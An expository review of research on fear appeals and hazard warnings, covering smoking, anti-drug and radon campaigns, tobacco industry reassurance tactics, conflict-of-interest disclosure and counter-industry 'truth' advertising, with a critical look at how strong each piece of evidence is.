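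Defenders of fear appeals reply that six studies are too few to overturn hundreds of others, and that behaviour changed in the larger collection too. Researchers also disagree about what the six show. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite the 2013 analysis as evidence of negative effects, while a later meta-analysis cites it for a positive but not statistically significant effect on behaviour (*d* = 0.11, from eight comparisons). Both descriptions could be fair, because when there is an interaction, the effect can be negative under one condition and still positive on average.

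Kok and colleagues revived the argument in 2018, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists the seven published replies. By the end, both sides agreed that threat has small effects at best on people who doubt they can act, unless something else in the intervention raises their efficacy. They still disagreed about whether threat alone helps such people a little, has no effect or harms them. The evidence doesn't settle this, so it would be unwise to base a campaign on the most favourable answer.

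### Which kind of efficacy helps?

Most earlier meta-analyses combined response efficacy and self-efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) separated them in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*. They pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, left out attitudes, and found an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour.

Fear appeals were more effective when they told people that the recommended action works (0.35, against 0.18 for messages that didn't mention it). Telling people that they were able to do it made no detectable difference (0.29 against 0.31). This doesn't necessarily contradict the conclusion of Ruiter's group that self-efficacy matters most, because Bigsby and Albarracín coded what the messages contained, while Ruiter's group was concerned with what people believe. Telling someone who has failed to quit smoking six times that it will be easy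 may do very little for their self-efficacy, and a free course of nicotine patches might do more.

Bigsby and Albarracín also distinguished messages that leave efficacy out from those that undermine it. Some experimenters create low efficacy by telling people that the action is unreliable, for instance that one can catch HIV even while using a condom. The 17 comparisons that used such statements had an average effect of 0.23, even though a boomerang effect should be most likely under these conditions. The ten in which the message called the action difficult averaged 0.09, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.23. That is the weakest result in the analysis and is compatible with no effect, but it does not show a boomerang effect.

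The experiments that would answer the question directly hardly exist. Only one in their collection varied the two kinds of efficacy independently and measured intentions or behaviour. It was a 1987 study by Wurtele and Maddux, who tried to persuade women to exercise. Tannenbaum and colleagues list the effect of the more threatening message in each of its four conditions, with 40 women in each comparison:

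- 1.42 with no efficacy information
- 0.75 with information that exercise works
- −0.11 with encouragement that the reader could do it
- 1.22 with both

The threat had its largest effect with no efficacy information and no effect when accompanied only by encouragement. No theory predicts this pattern, and it may not be real, because each figure has a margin of error of about ±0.6. There is little evidence either that self-efficacy statements are essential or that they are useless.

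Newer research has added many experiments but few measures of behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024. Fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, and made people more likely to look for information or talk about the message. In the only study that recorded vaccinations, people who saw a flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get the vaccine when the flipchart included a fear appeal.

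### Warnings on cigarette packs

Most participants in laboratory studies see a message only once. In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) tested warnings in smokers' daily lives. They recruited 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina and put labels on their cigarette packs for four weeks, randomly assigning half to get pictures of the damage smoking does and half to get text-only warnings.

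During the trial, 40% of the smokers with pictures tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had gone at least a week without smoking. The difference in quit attempts corresponds to a *d* of about 0.14 under the conversion that Tannenbaum and colleagues applied to yes-or-no outcomes, which divides the logarithm of the odds ratio by 1.81.

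This is about half the laboratory average, but smoking is among the hardest habits to break. The smokers reported their own quitting, and those who got the pictures may have felt more pressure to say they had tried. Still, the trial is evidence that fear appeals can change behaviour outside a laboratory, contrary to the complaint that they never have. It probably understates the effect of warnings in general, since both groups got one.

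### Tips From Former Smokers

In March 2012 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched "Tips From Former Smokers", the first national anti-smoking campaign funded by the US government. In one advertisement, Terrie Hall, who had lost her larynx to cancer, showed how she got ready for the day by putting in her false teeth, putting on her wig and fitting the device that let her speak. The television advertisements gave either a free telephone number, 1-800-QUIT-NOW, or a website where smokers could get help.

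For *Effect of the first federally funded US antismoking national media campaign*, McAfee, Davis and colleagues (2013) interviewed 3,051 smokers before and after the three-month campaign. Of these, 78% remembered seeing at least one advertisement. The share who had recently tried to quit rose from 31.1% to 34.8%. Scaled to the whole country, that increase meant about 1.64 million additional smokers trying to quit, of whom about 220,000 were still not smoking at the second interview.

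Those national figures are based on the assumption that the campaign caused the whole increase. The advertisements ran everywhere, so there was no unexposed group for comparison, and the estimate includes the effect of anything else that encouraged smokers to quit that spring. Calls to the quitline are better evidence that the advertisements had some effect. They rose from 157,675 in the same weeks of 2011 to 365,194 during the campaign, an increase of 132%, and it is hard to think of anything else that would have led so many people to call.

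The following year the campaign's evaluators ran a randomised trial, buying extra advertising in randomly chosen media markets and the standard amount in the others. McAfee and colleagues report in *Increasing the dose of television advertising in a national antismoking media campaign* (2017) that 38.9% of smokers in the heavily advertised markets tried to quit, compared with 34.9% elsewhere. The difference corresponds to a *d* of about 0.10, almost the same as the before-and-after increase in 2012. Because the trial compared more advertising with less, it doesn't measure the effect of the whole campaign, but it rules out the season or the economy as the only reason quitting rose.

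An effect of 0.10 would look disappointing in a laboratory, but it adds up to a very large one across tens of millions of smokers. Xu, Alexander and colleagues (2015), in *A cost-effectiveness analysis of the first federally funded antismoking campaign*, estimated that the 2012 campaign cost about $480 for each smoker who quit. Even if only a tenth as many smokers quit as they estimated, few medical treatments would save lives as cheaply.

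### The Montana Meth Project

The Montana Meth Project began in 2005 with money from Thomas Siebel, a software billionaire. It aimed to stop teenagers from trying methamphetamine, under the slogan "Not Even Once", and ran graphic advertisements across the state. In one, a girl in the shower notices blood in the water and turns to see her future self, an addict, bleeding on the floor.

In Montana's school surveys, the share of high-school students who had ever used methamphetamine fell from 8.3% in 2005 to 4.6% in 2007, a drop of 45%. Several other states copied the campaign. But use had already been falling in Montana, from 13.5% in 1999, and it was also falling in states where the advertisements had never run. Nationally, it fell from 6.2% to 4.4% over the same two years. New federal limits on the sale of cold medicines used to make the drug took effect in 2006.

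Anderson (2010), in *Does Information Matter?*, took the earlier trend into account and compared Montana with states that had no campaign. The remaining effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, which rules out attributing the whole 45% decline to the campaign. The advertisements may still have had some effect. If the decline of 1999 to 2005 had simply continued, about 6.6% of students would have used the drug by 2007, and the actual figure was lower. However, data from one state, surveyed every two years, can't distinguish a modest success from ordinary fluctuation.

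*Drugs, Money, and Graphic Ads* (Erceg-Hurn, 2008) also reports some unwelcome results from the project's own surveys. The share of teenagers who saw no risk in using methamphetamine tripled after six months of advertising, and up to half thought the advertisements exaggerated. The tripling started from a very small base, so it may reflect a few students giving joke answers. Both findings come from before-and-after surveys with no comparison group. That weakness also undermines the project's claim of success, so a critic who rejects the 45% because of it can't rely heavily on the tripling.

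### The National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign

Between 1998 and 2004 the US Congress provided nearly $1 billion for advertisements, most of them meant to keep young people from using marijuana and other drugs. Congress also paid for an unusually thorough evaluation. *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on Youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) describes four rounds of home interviews with a nationally representative sample of young people, 8,117 in the first round and 5,126 in the fourth. Because the evaluators interviewed the same people repeatedly, they could check whether those who had seen more advertisements at one round were less likely to have started using marijuana by the next.

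Most of the analyses found no effect from the anti-marijuana advertisements, and the few that did find an effect found an unfavourable one. Young people who had seen more advertisements by the third round of the study were somewhat more likely to have started using marijuana by the fourth. In another comparison, greater exposure predicted weaker intentions to avoid the drug and a weaker sense that other people disapproved of it.

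The evaluators measured these associations with gamma, a statistic that compares pairs of people. For starting marijuana, it compares pairs of teenagers in which one saw more of the advertisements than the other and only one started using the drug. If exposure made no difference, the more exposed teenager would be the one who started in half of these pairs, and gamma would be 0. The estimate was 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.22), which means that the more exposed teenager was the one who started in about 55.5% of pairs.

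This is the best-known evidence of a boomerang effect from a large campaign, but it is suggestive, not conclusive. The interval only just excludes no effect, and the evaluators ran many tests, so one or two could have reached significance by chance. Exposure also wasn't random. The evaluators adjusted for many differences between young people who saw many advertisements and those who saw few, but teenagers already curious about marijuana might have paid more attention to them. The evidence that the campaign had no worthwhile benefit is much stronger, because the sample was large and the evaluators looked for a benefit repeatedly.

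We also can't blame fear in particular, because only some of the advertisements showed frightening consequences. Others taught ways to refuse drugs or promoted hobbies and friendships. Hornik and colleagues suggest two explanations for a boomerang effect, and neither involves fear. Teenagers may have resented being told what to do (reactance), or they may have concluded from the number of advertisements that everyone else was smoking marijuana.

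In 2005 the campaign switched to a theme of independence, under the name "Above the Influence". A later study of students in 20 communities, led by Michael Slater, found that 8% of those familiar with the new advertisements started using marijuana, compared with 12% of those who weren't. That fits the reactance explanation, but students who remember an anti-drug slogan probably differ from those who don't in other ways too.

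### Why campaigns vary more than experiments

The laboratory results didn't predict that drugs would be a difficult subject. When Tannenbaum and colleagues divided their samples by topic, drinking and drugs had the highest average effect of any named topic, 0.49, compared with 0.26 for smoking. Yet only the smoking campaign succeeded in the field. A campaign planner who relied on the laboratory averages would have funded the wrong topic, although the differences between topics weren't statistically reliable.

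Some of the gap comes from who is watching. Participants in an experiment have agreed to take part and usually have nothing else to look at, while a frightened smoker at home can leave the room. Even in the laboratory, effects were smaller among the general public (0.14) than among university students (0.34). Tannenbaum and colleagues did not count this as a reliable difference because the two confidence intervals overlap. That test is strict, because intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between two averages is significant. The difference here is about 2.3 times its standard error. It may still be a fluke, since it is one of many comparisons, but it is also what one would expect if students are a captive audience.

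Because people choose which messages to pay attention to, campaigns are also harder to evaluate. Researchers usually have to ask people what they remember seeing, and memory depends on interest. Smokers who are already thinking of quitting may notice more anti-smoking advertisements, which would make a useless campaign look effective. Teenagers who are drawn to drugs may notice more anti-drug advertisements, which would make a harmless campaign look harmful. The randomised trial of extra advertising for Tips avoids this problem by comparing whole markets, including people who didn't notice the advertisements.

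Repeating a message could make it more effective or more counterproductive. Smokers who see more Tips advertisements appear to make more attempts to quit. Young people typically saw two or three anti-drug advertisements a week for years, and if each one was a small reminder that other teenagers use drugs, those reminders would add up too. Laboratory research offers little guidance on repetition, since most experimenters show a message once and measure its effect the same day.

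Finally, the campaigns differed in what they offered a frightened viewer. Fear appeals are less good at encouraging repeated actions such as quitting smoking, but a viewer can call a quitline once, immediately, and the person who answers can help with the rest. Most viewers of the anti-smoking advertisements were also adults who already smoked, and many smokers want to stop. The anti-drug campaigns asked teenagers to go on not using a drug. Most had never used it, so they had no behaviour to change, and the advertisements gave them no action to take.

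## When does learning of a hidden hazard leave people reassured?

Someone who hears about a hazard and does nothing may have concluded that he is safe, rather than being frightened or in denial. In Witte's model, people who see little threat don't go on to consider how to respond, so a list of steps to take would not affect them. Others feel the threat but then decide that somebody has dealt with it, or that a firm willing to admit a danger must be honest about the rest.

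### "It will not happen to me"

New Jersey officials began warning residents about natural radon in the mid-1980s, and the most common reaction was apathy, according to *Public Response to the Risk from Geological Radon* (Sandman, Weinstein and Klotz, 1987). The paper drew on a statewide survey of 800 residents and on questionnaires from another 141 who were potentially at risk or had already responded to information about the gas.

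*Optimistic biases in public perceptions of the risk from radon*, a survey of 657 randomly chosen New Jersey homeowners, suggests one reason. People who had not tested their homes tended to believe that they were less at risk than their neighbours, though they could not all be safer than average. They also interpreted ambiguous clues in their own favour. For instance, one homeowner might decide that his draughty windows let radon out, while his neighbour decides that his new windows keep it out.

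This tendency, called optimistic bias, need not involve fear. Another of the survey's findings looks more like denial, because homeowners can reasonably doubt that they will get lung cancer, but not that it would be serious. Fewer than half of the people who knew that radon can cause lung cancer would say that it would be serious if they became ill from radon.

### A video about risk and a video about test kits

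If optimism keeps people from testing, correcting it should lead more people to test. Weinstein, Lyon and colleagues (1998), in *Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change*, checked this in Columbus, Ohio, where about two-thirds to three-quarters of homes exceeded the recommended radon limit. They were testing the precaution adoption process model, in which people start out unaware of a precaution, then hear of it without giving it much thought, then try to decide about it. Some decide against it. The rest decide to take it, then do so, and keep it up if it needs repeating. The model's main claim is that different things hold people back at different stages.

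All participants watched a six-minute video of basic facts about radon. The researchers kept those who then said they were undecided about testing, or had decided to test but not yet done so, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group received a five-minute video about how common high radon levels were in Columbus, with pictures of local homes and an interview with a city health official. Another received a five-minute video that explained how to test and recommended a particular kit, along with a form for ordering the kit for $7. A third group received both videos and the form, and the fourth received nothing more. Nine or ten weeks later, interviewers telephoned the 1,897 people in the final sample to ask whether they had ordered a test.

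| Group | Undecided people who ordered a test | People who had decided to test and ordered one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| Risk video | 3.5% | 10.4% |
| How-to-test video and order form | 10.1% | 32.5% |
| Both | 18.7% | 35.8% |

The risk video changed beliefs a great deal but had almost no effect on test orders. Viewers' ratings of their risk rose from 2.3 to 3.4 on a five-point scale, and 42% of the undecided moved at least one stage closer to testing, compared with 19% of those who received nothing more. If researchers had measured only intentions, they would have considered the video a success. But when the two columns are combined, about 8% of the people who saw only the risk video ordered a test, against 7% of those who saw neither video and 26% of those who saw only the how-to-test video.

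The model also explains why undecided people ordered fewer tests. They had to take two steps, and if the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply. The how-to-test video moved 36.4% of undecided people closer to testing, and 32.5% of those who had already decided went on to order. Multiplying these figures predicts that 11.8% of undecided people would order a test, close to the 10.1% who did. For those who received both videos, the same calculation predicts 19.5%, and 18.7% ordered. The match is impressive, but the researchers made the calculation only after seeing that the how-to-test video had unexpectedly persuaded some undecided people. They also acknowledge that they have not proved distinct stages exist.

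The participants were unusually likely to respond to any message. They had agreed to watch videos about radon, 77% were college graduates, and the researchers had excluded anyone who had decided against testing. An order form might have much less effect on people who had to be persuaded to look at the information at all.

Even these people remained optimistic about their own homes. They learned from the risk video that 73% of homes in the community had high radon levels, but on average they put the chance that their own home did at 54%. The video raised their estimates of both their own risk and their neighbours', but it raised the estimates for neighbours by more, so the gap between the two grew from 4.7 to 8.7 percentage points.

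### "Someone has fixed it"

The cancer reports of the early 1950s alarmed smokers. In 1950 American and British researchers published studies showing that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers. *Reader's Digest* published "Cancer by the Carton" in December 1952, and a year later newspapers reported that painting cigarette tar on mice caused tumours. Cigarette consumption per American adult fell by about 9% between 1952 and 1954.

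In January 1954 the tobacco companies replied with the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers. *The perils of ignoring history* (2009) reports that the companies declared the public's health their concern above all others and promised to make various changes in good faith. The paper lists the introduction of "safer" products among the industry's later tactics.

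The filter cigarette was the most important of these products. Filters had less than 1% of the American market in 1950, about half by 1960 and more than 90% by 1980. "Light" cigarettes came later. Brands that yielded 15 milligrams of tar or less in a smoking machine had about 2% of the market in 1967 and about 80% by the late 1990s. Consumption per adult had passed its 1952 level by 1958 and kept rising until 1963.

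We can't tell from these figures how much of the recovery was due to the Frank Statement, to filters or to ordinary advertising. But the speed of the switch suggests that many smokers were worried enough to change brands, and filter cigarette makers certainly advertised to worried smokers.

Switching brands did them little good. A smoking machine takes the same puff every time, but a smoker who gets less nicotine can puff harder or more often, or cover the filter's ventilation holes with his fingers. The American Cancer Society followed more than 900,000 adults from 1982 and found that smokers of low-tar brands died of lung cancer at about the same rate as smokers of medium-tar filter brands. Smokers of high-tar unfiltered cigarettes had a higher rate, so the first filters may have helped some people a little. However, the National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that there was no convincing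 evidence that changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. The US Surgeon General's 2014 report attributed an increased risk of adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer, to design changes since the 1950s.

The efficacy theories are based on what people believe about a remedy, so a false remedy can count as effective action. A smoker who switched to filters in 1955 might have believed that smoking was dangerous, that filters removed the danger and that he could easily buy them. He would have scored positive on Witte's questionnaire, like the householder who ordered a radon test, and under the model he would have counted as controlling the danger. Unlike radon fans, however, the filters didn't work. A false remedy may also keep people from a real one, such as quitting.

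### "They told us, so they must be honest"

A warning may also make people trust whoever issued it. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013) showed advertisements to people in Israel, with or without a warning about side effects. In one experiment, 71 smokers could order an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes for delivery within a day or in three months. In another, 74 women could buy an artificial sweetener immediately or two weeks after seeing the advertisement. In a third, 76 men rated a hair-loss drug immediately or two weeks later.

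| Average result | No delay, no warning | No delay, warning | Delay, no warning | Delay, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packs of cigarettes ordered | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| Packages of sweetener ordered | 5.50 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 2.92 |
| Rating of the hair-loss drug (out of 7) | 4.29 | 3.17 | 3.35 | 4.94 |

The warnings put people off when there was no delay, but made the products more attractive when there was one. Steinhart and her co-authors explain the reversal using construal-level theory, which holds that people think about distant things in more abstract terms. On this account, the particular side effect fades with time, leaving a general impression that the advertisement was candid. The hair-loss experiment supports this, since the warning made no immediate difference to trust but raised it from 3.35 to 4.88 out of 7 after two weeks. In a fourth experiment, 34 men all saw a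 warning about an erectile-dysfunction drug. They trusted the advertisement more if they thought the drug would go on sale the following year rather than soon.

The experiments were small and their effects very large, which is a reason for caution. Each group in the cigarette experiment had about 18 people. The highest group average was 5.16 packs, with a standard deviation of 7.38. Since nobody can order fewer than zero packs, a few very large orders must have raised that average. Several key comparisons only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and one or two just missed it.

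The underlying theory is also in dispute. When many laboratories tested whether distance in time makes people think more abstractly, they found an effect of *d* = 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the original research. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply defending the theory, cites other large preregistered studies that support it. Even if the theory is wrong, warnings might gain trust over time for some other reason, but four small experiments can't establish that they do.

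Trust might also depend on whether the firm chose to give the warning. Steinhart's team tried to compare compulsory warnings with voluntary ones, but most participants did not believe that a company would volunteer a warning. The study therefore does not show how people react when a firm clearly has volunteered one, as AI companies have.

### Does admitting a conflict of interest help?

People who give advice sometimes have to admit that they profit from it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argue that such disclosures can leave the public worse off. In their experiment with 147 students, "estimators" saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds and earned more for accurate guesses of its value. "Advisors" examined each jar closely and wrote a suggested value for an estimator to read. Some advisors earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others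 when the estimator guessed too high. Only some of the estimators paired with the second group read a note, in bold type, about their advisor's conflict of interest.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages:

| | Advisor paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
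| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisors to raise their suggestions by $4, but the gap between the suggestions and the estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50. The researchers suggest that advisors may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice, or because they felt less guilty once the estimators had fair warning.

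The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and the average guess of the estimators who knew about the conflict was almost exactly right. Their individual guesses were more scattered than those of the estimators who did not know, so their errors were larger. The students generally undervalued the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved their guesses closer to the true value, and discounting the advice in those cases made them less accurate.

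Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people with better information estimated the sale prices of local houses. The four houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisors with a conflict of interest suggested about $236,000 when the conflict was secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. A later direct replication again found that disclosure made advice more biased, but found little or no sign that the people advised did worse. The evidence that disclosure biases advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the people who receive it.

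These experiments provide little evidence that disclosure reassures people. If anything, estimators who learned of the conflict relied on the advice somewhat less. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, suggest that some people take the admission as a sign of trustworthiness. But Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *Insinuation Anxiety*, found in four experiments that disclosing a conflict reduced trust. Patients may still follow advice they distrust because rejecting it would imply that the doctor is corrupt, and a researcher who counted only how many people took the advice could mistake this for reassurance.

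Other experimenters have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisors can lose their reputations or face penalties. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made lying too easy to detect. The advisors knew that the true value lay within a narrow range, so a suggestion outside it had to be a lie. A doctor who takes money from a drug company and sincerely believes in its drug is much harder to catch. The objection is a good one, and it suggests that disclosure might work when someone can check the advice afterwards, which the public usually can't do with a hidden hazard.

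### Hazard and outrage

Peter Sandman, one of the radon researchers, became better known for the formula "risk = hazard + outrage". Hazard is what experts mean by risk, roughly how much harm something does and how likely that harm is. Outrage is everything else that upsets people about a danger. People are more outraged when someone imposes the danger on them, when it is industrial rather than natural, and when it is unfair, unfamiliar or secret. The formula isn't meant for calculation, since neither part has a unit.

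Sandman compared two public reactions to radioactive hazards in New Jersey. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Placing risk between panic and apathy* recounts how residents ignored warnings about high levels of natural radon, while angry citizens blocked a plan involving soil containing low-level radioactive waste, which state experts considered an insignificant threat. Homeowners had nobody to blame for natural radon. *Beyond Communication and Risk in a Post-Pandemic World*, a Spanish survey, gives the same explanation for the low concern about radon decades later.

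But the two New Jersey hazards also differed in what a response would cost. Residents could oppose the soil plan at little expense and let the state find another solution, whereas homeowners with high radon had to pay for the repair themselves. We would expect the same behaviour from self-interest even if people felt no outrage.

Cigarettes fit the theory fairly well. In the early 1950s the hazard was enormous, but smoking was voluntary and familiar, and few people had reason to be angry with the manufacturers. The Frank Statement presented the companies as concerned and responsive, which should have kept outrage low. But smokers reacted to the cancer reports before the industry's deception became public and campaigners could use it, so outrage was not necessary for action.

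The Columbus experiment is harder to explain by outrage. All four groups faced the same natural hazard, radon, with no one to blame for it, but the share of people who ordered a test ranged from 7% to 31%, mostly because only some of them had an order form. Outrage may be a good guide to which hazards people will protest about, but it is less useful for predicting whether they will take a small precaution at home.

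### When is reassurance justified?

Reassurance is justified when it rests on evidence that would probably have been different if the hazard were real. Suppose that 70% of homes in a town have high radon, and a householder uses a test that is right 95% of the time. Out of 100 homes tested, 3.5 would have high radon and wrongly test low, and 28.5 would have low radon and correctly test low. A low result therefore reduces her chance of having high radon from 70% to about 11% (3.5 / 32). A feeling that her house is fine would leave her chance at 70% if people in high-radon homes have that feeling just as often as people in low-radon homes.

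The Frank Statement fails this test because companies selling deadly cigarettes had at least as much reason to publish it as companies selling harmless ones. A compulsory disclosure of a conflict of interest also fails if people take it as proof of good character, since honest and dishonest advisors have to sign the same form. Smokers could see the filter turn brown, which looked like evidence that it worked, but it would have turned brown whether or not they were inhaling less tar overall.

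Even after a good test, people still have to decide how much danger is acceptable. *Using the precaution adoption process model and the health belief model* (Maier, Hayes and Munday, 2023) reports on homeowners in southeastern Ontario who were given radon tests. Of the 1,046 who completed one, 527 had levels above the World Health Organization's guideline of 100 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per cubic metre. Among those who answered a second survey, the share who thought someone in the household was likely to get sick from radon was 49 percentage points lower than before the test.

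Some of that fall came from a change in the question, which had originally asked people to imagine that radon was in their home. Some of it was reasonable, because most households slightly above the guideline will never have a case of lung cancer caused by radon. But the share who agreed that reducing the radon would reduce the chance of illness also fell, by 23 points, although that question's wording had not changed. Lowering radon reduces the risk at any level, since the risk of lung cancer rises by about 16% for every 100 becquerels.

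Canada's guideline is 200 becquerels, and many people whose results fell between the two numbers concluded that they had no problem. One homeowner with a reading of 185 could not imagine that it was "that serious". If the risk of lung cancer rises by 16% per 100 becquerels, it is about 30% higher at that reading than in a house with almost no radon. People who have never smoked have a small risk to begin with, so they might sensibly decide not to pay for a fan. The same percentage increase adds much more risk for a smoker, yet households with a current or former smoker had only about half the odds of deciding to fix the problem, as opposed to remaining undecided.

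## Does exposing an industry's deception change behaviour?

Exposing a manufacturer's misleading claim may undo the reassurance the claim gave. Massachusetts ran advertisements against "light" cigarettes, which many worried smokers had taken up in the mistaken belief that they were safer. Slater reports in *Media Campaigns and Tobacco Control* that 32% of people surveyed in the state believed light cigarettes might reduce health risks, compared with 49% elsewhere in the country. People in Massachusetts may have been more sceptical before the advertisements ran, and the survey did not show whether anyone smoked less.

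The Massachusetts advertisements corrected a belief about the product. Counter-industry messages attack both the hazard and the conduct of the firms behind it. Campaigners have aimed most of these messages at teenagers, hoping to stop them from starting to smoke.

### Why campaigners turned to anger

Most American teenagers in the 1990s had already heard that smoking kills, so they learned little from another warning about lung cancer. *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002), a report for the foundation behind the national "truth" campaign, reports that the campaigners assumed teenagers start smoking because it seems independent, daring and rebellious. If so, a frightening warning could make smoking more appealing by making it seem more daring.

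Anti-industry campaigners tried to turn teenage rebellion against the cigarette companies. SRITA's *Truth Campaign*, part of a Stanford University collection of tobacco advertising, explains that the campaign's advertisements present smoking as the result of industry manipulation rather than a free choice. This uses reactance, the urge to resist pressure, which often works against health campaigns. A teenager who resents being told not to smoke may also resent a company that has planned to make him smoke.

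Unlike the anti-drug campaigns, the approach also gives non-users something to do. A teenager who refuses a cigarette is defying a corporation.

But the campaigners never entirely stopped using fear. In "Body Bags", the best-known national advertisement, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters, one for each person killed by smoking that day. This could make viewers angry with the company, afraid of dying, or both, so evaluations of such advertisements can't measure the effect of anger without fear.

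### California and Florida

In 1988 Californians voted to raise the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and spend a fifth of the proceeds on reducing smoking. The state produced 113 advertisements in the first year of its campaign. Many attacked the tobacco industry, an approach that the National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media Interventions* calls a radical departure from earlier campaigns.

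Adult smoking in California fell from 22.7% in 1989 to 18% in 1993, about twice as fast as in the whole country, and then levelled off. The tax itself would have led some people to quit, and the campaign also covered second-hand smoke and how to quit. But the National Cancer Institute's *Changing Adolescent Smoking* reports that neither California nor Massachusetts, which combined advertising with school programmes, achieved a sustained fall in adolescent smoking.

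Florida's "truth" campaign, launched in 1998, targeted young people. Its advertisements showed teenagers confronting the industry, and its designers marketed it as a brand, hoping that influential teenagers would take it up. After a year, smoking had fallen from 18.5% to 15% among middle-school students and from 27.4% to 25.2% among high-school students. Cigarette prices were also rising, and the evaluators argued that the fall was too large for prices to explain, but Slater points out that they don't appear to have controlled for prices.

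The end of the Florida campaign provides another test, because smoking should have risen afterwards if the advertisements had been holding it down. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) compared six telephone surveys from the campaign years with surveys in 2004 and 2006, each of about 1,800 young people. Smoking was still falling in 2004. By 2006 it had risen significantly, but only among those aged 16 or older. This is consistent with the campaign's effects wearing off slowly, although other things in Florida could have changed over those years.

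### What the company documents supplied

In November 1998 the tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement created the American Legacy Foundation, which launched a national version of the "truth" campaign in February 2000. It also required the companies to publish their internal files. Together with files from a separate Minnesota case, these came to an estimated 40 million pages, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*.

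Campaigners could now quote the industry's own files. These showed that R.J. Reynolds had worked on mild-flavoured cigarettes for young beginners, and that R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris had designed the Camel and Marlboro campaigns to target underage smokers, among others. Earlier files, which the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed, described plans to link brands with being daring and self-assured and to present smoking as an initiation into adulthood. These plans were hard to reconcile with the concern for public health that the companies had professed since the Frank Statement.

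Teenagers could dismiss a health official's warning as exaggerated, as many did with Montana's methamphetamine advertisements, but a company memo was harder to dismiss that way. They already knew that smoking was dangerous, but they learned something new from the memos. *Designing a tobacco counter-marketing campaign for African American youth* describes focus groups in which few participants knew that the industry had tried to attract them. Learning of it made them angry.

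### Attitudes after ten months

*Getting to the truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002), a journal article with the same title as the foundation's report, compared "truth" with Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign. It used telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds, 3,439 just before "truth" began and 6,233 ten months later. By then, 75% could describe at least one "truth" advertisement and 66% could describe one of Philip Morris's.

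Teenagers who recognised more of the "truth" advertisements were more critical of cigarette companies and less likely to think smoking made people look cool. They also had weaker intentions to smoke, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who recognised more of the Philip Morris advertisements had stronger intentions to smoke in the following year, and they were no more critical of the industry.

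As in the anti-drug evaluation, the teenagers who remembered more advertisements may have differed from the others to begin with. Slater finds it reassuring that the same method gave opposite results for the two campaigns, but this is only weak reassurance, since different advertisements could attract different viewers. Such differences are less likely to explain the unfavourable result for Philip Morris. Its advertisements appealed most to teenagers who had firmly decided not to smoke, so if those teenagers also remembered them best, the campaign should have looked more effective than it was.

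A comparison of states also shows an effect on trust in the industry. *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010* cites a study in which young adults living in states with aggressive counter-industry campaigns had 1.6 times the odds of believing that cigarette companies lie and twice the odds of believing that the companies deny cigarettes are addictive.

### Separating the campaign from prices and the existing decline

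Youth smoking was already falling when the "truth" campaign began, and cigarette prices had gone up after the 1998 settlement. The proportion of students who smoked fell by an average of 3.2% a year before the launch and 6.8% a year afterwards. That comparison can't separate the effect of the advertisements from the effect of the price rises.

*Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking* (Farrelly, Davis and colleagues, 2005) relied on the fact that some places received far more of the advertising than others. The foundation bought much of its airtime on cable channels, and the share of homes with cable varied between television markets. The researchers combined advertising records for 210 markets with a national survey of about 50,000 students each spring from 1997 to 2002.

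The study measured exposure in gross rating points, the percentage of the target audience reached multiplied by the number of times it was reached. Dividing by 100 gives the number of advertisements per teenager in the market. Totals ranged from 647 to 22,389 points, or about 6 to 224 advertisements per teenager.

To see how the comparison works, consider two invented markets with the following smoking rates.

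| | Few advertisements | Many advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking in 1999 | 26% | 24% |
| Smoking in 2002 | 20% | 16.5% |
| Fall | 6 points | 7.5 points |

A nationwide price rise or change in fashion would affect both markets. If smoking rates would otherwise have fallen by the same 6 points in both, the extra 1.5 points in the second market are the effect of its extra advertising. Prices also rose by different amounts in different states, so the researchers adjusted for each state's cigarette prices and tobacco-control spending. They also adjusted for local income and education.

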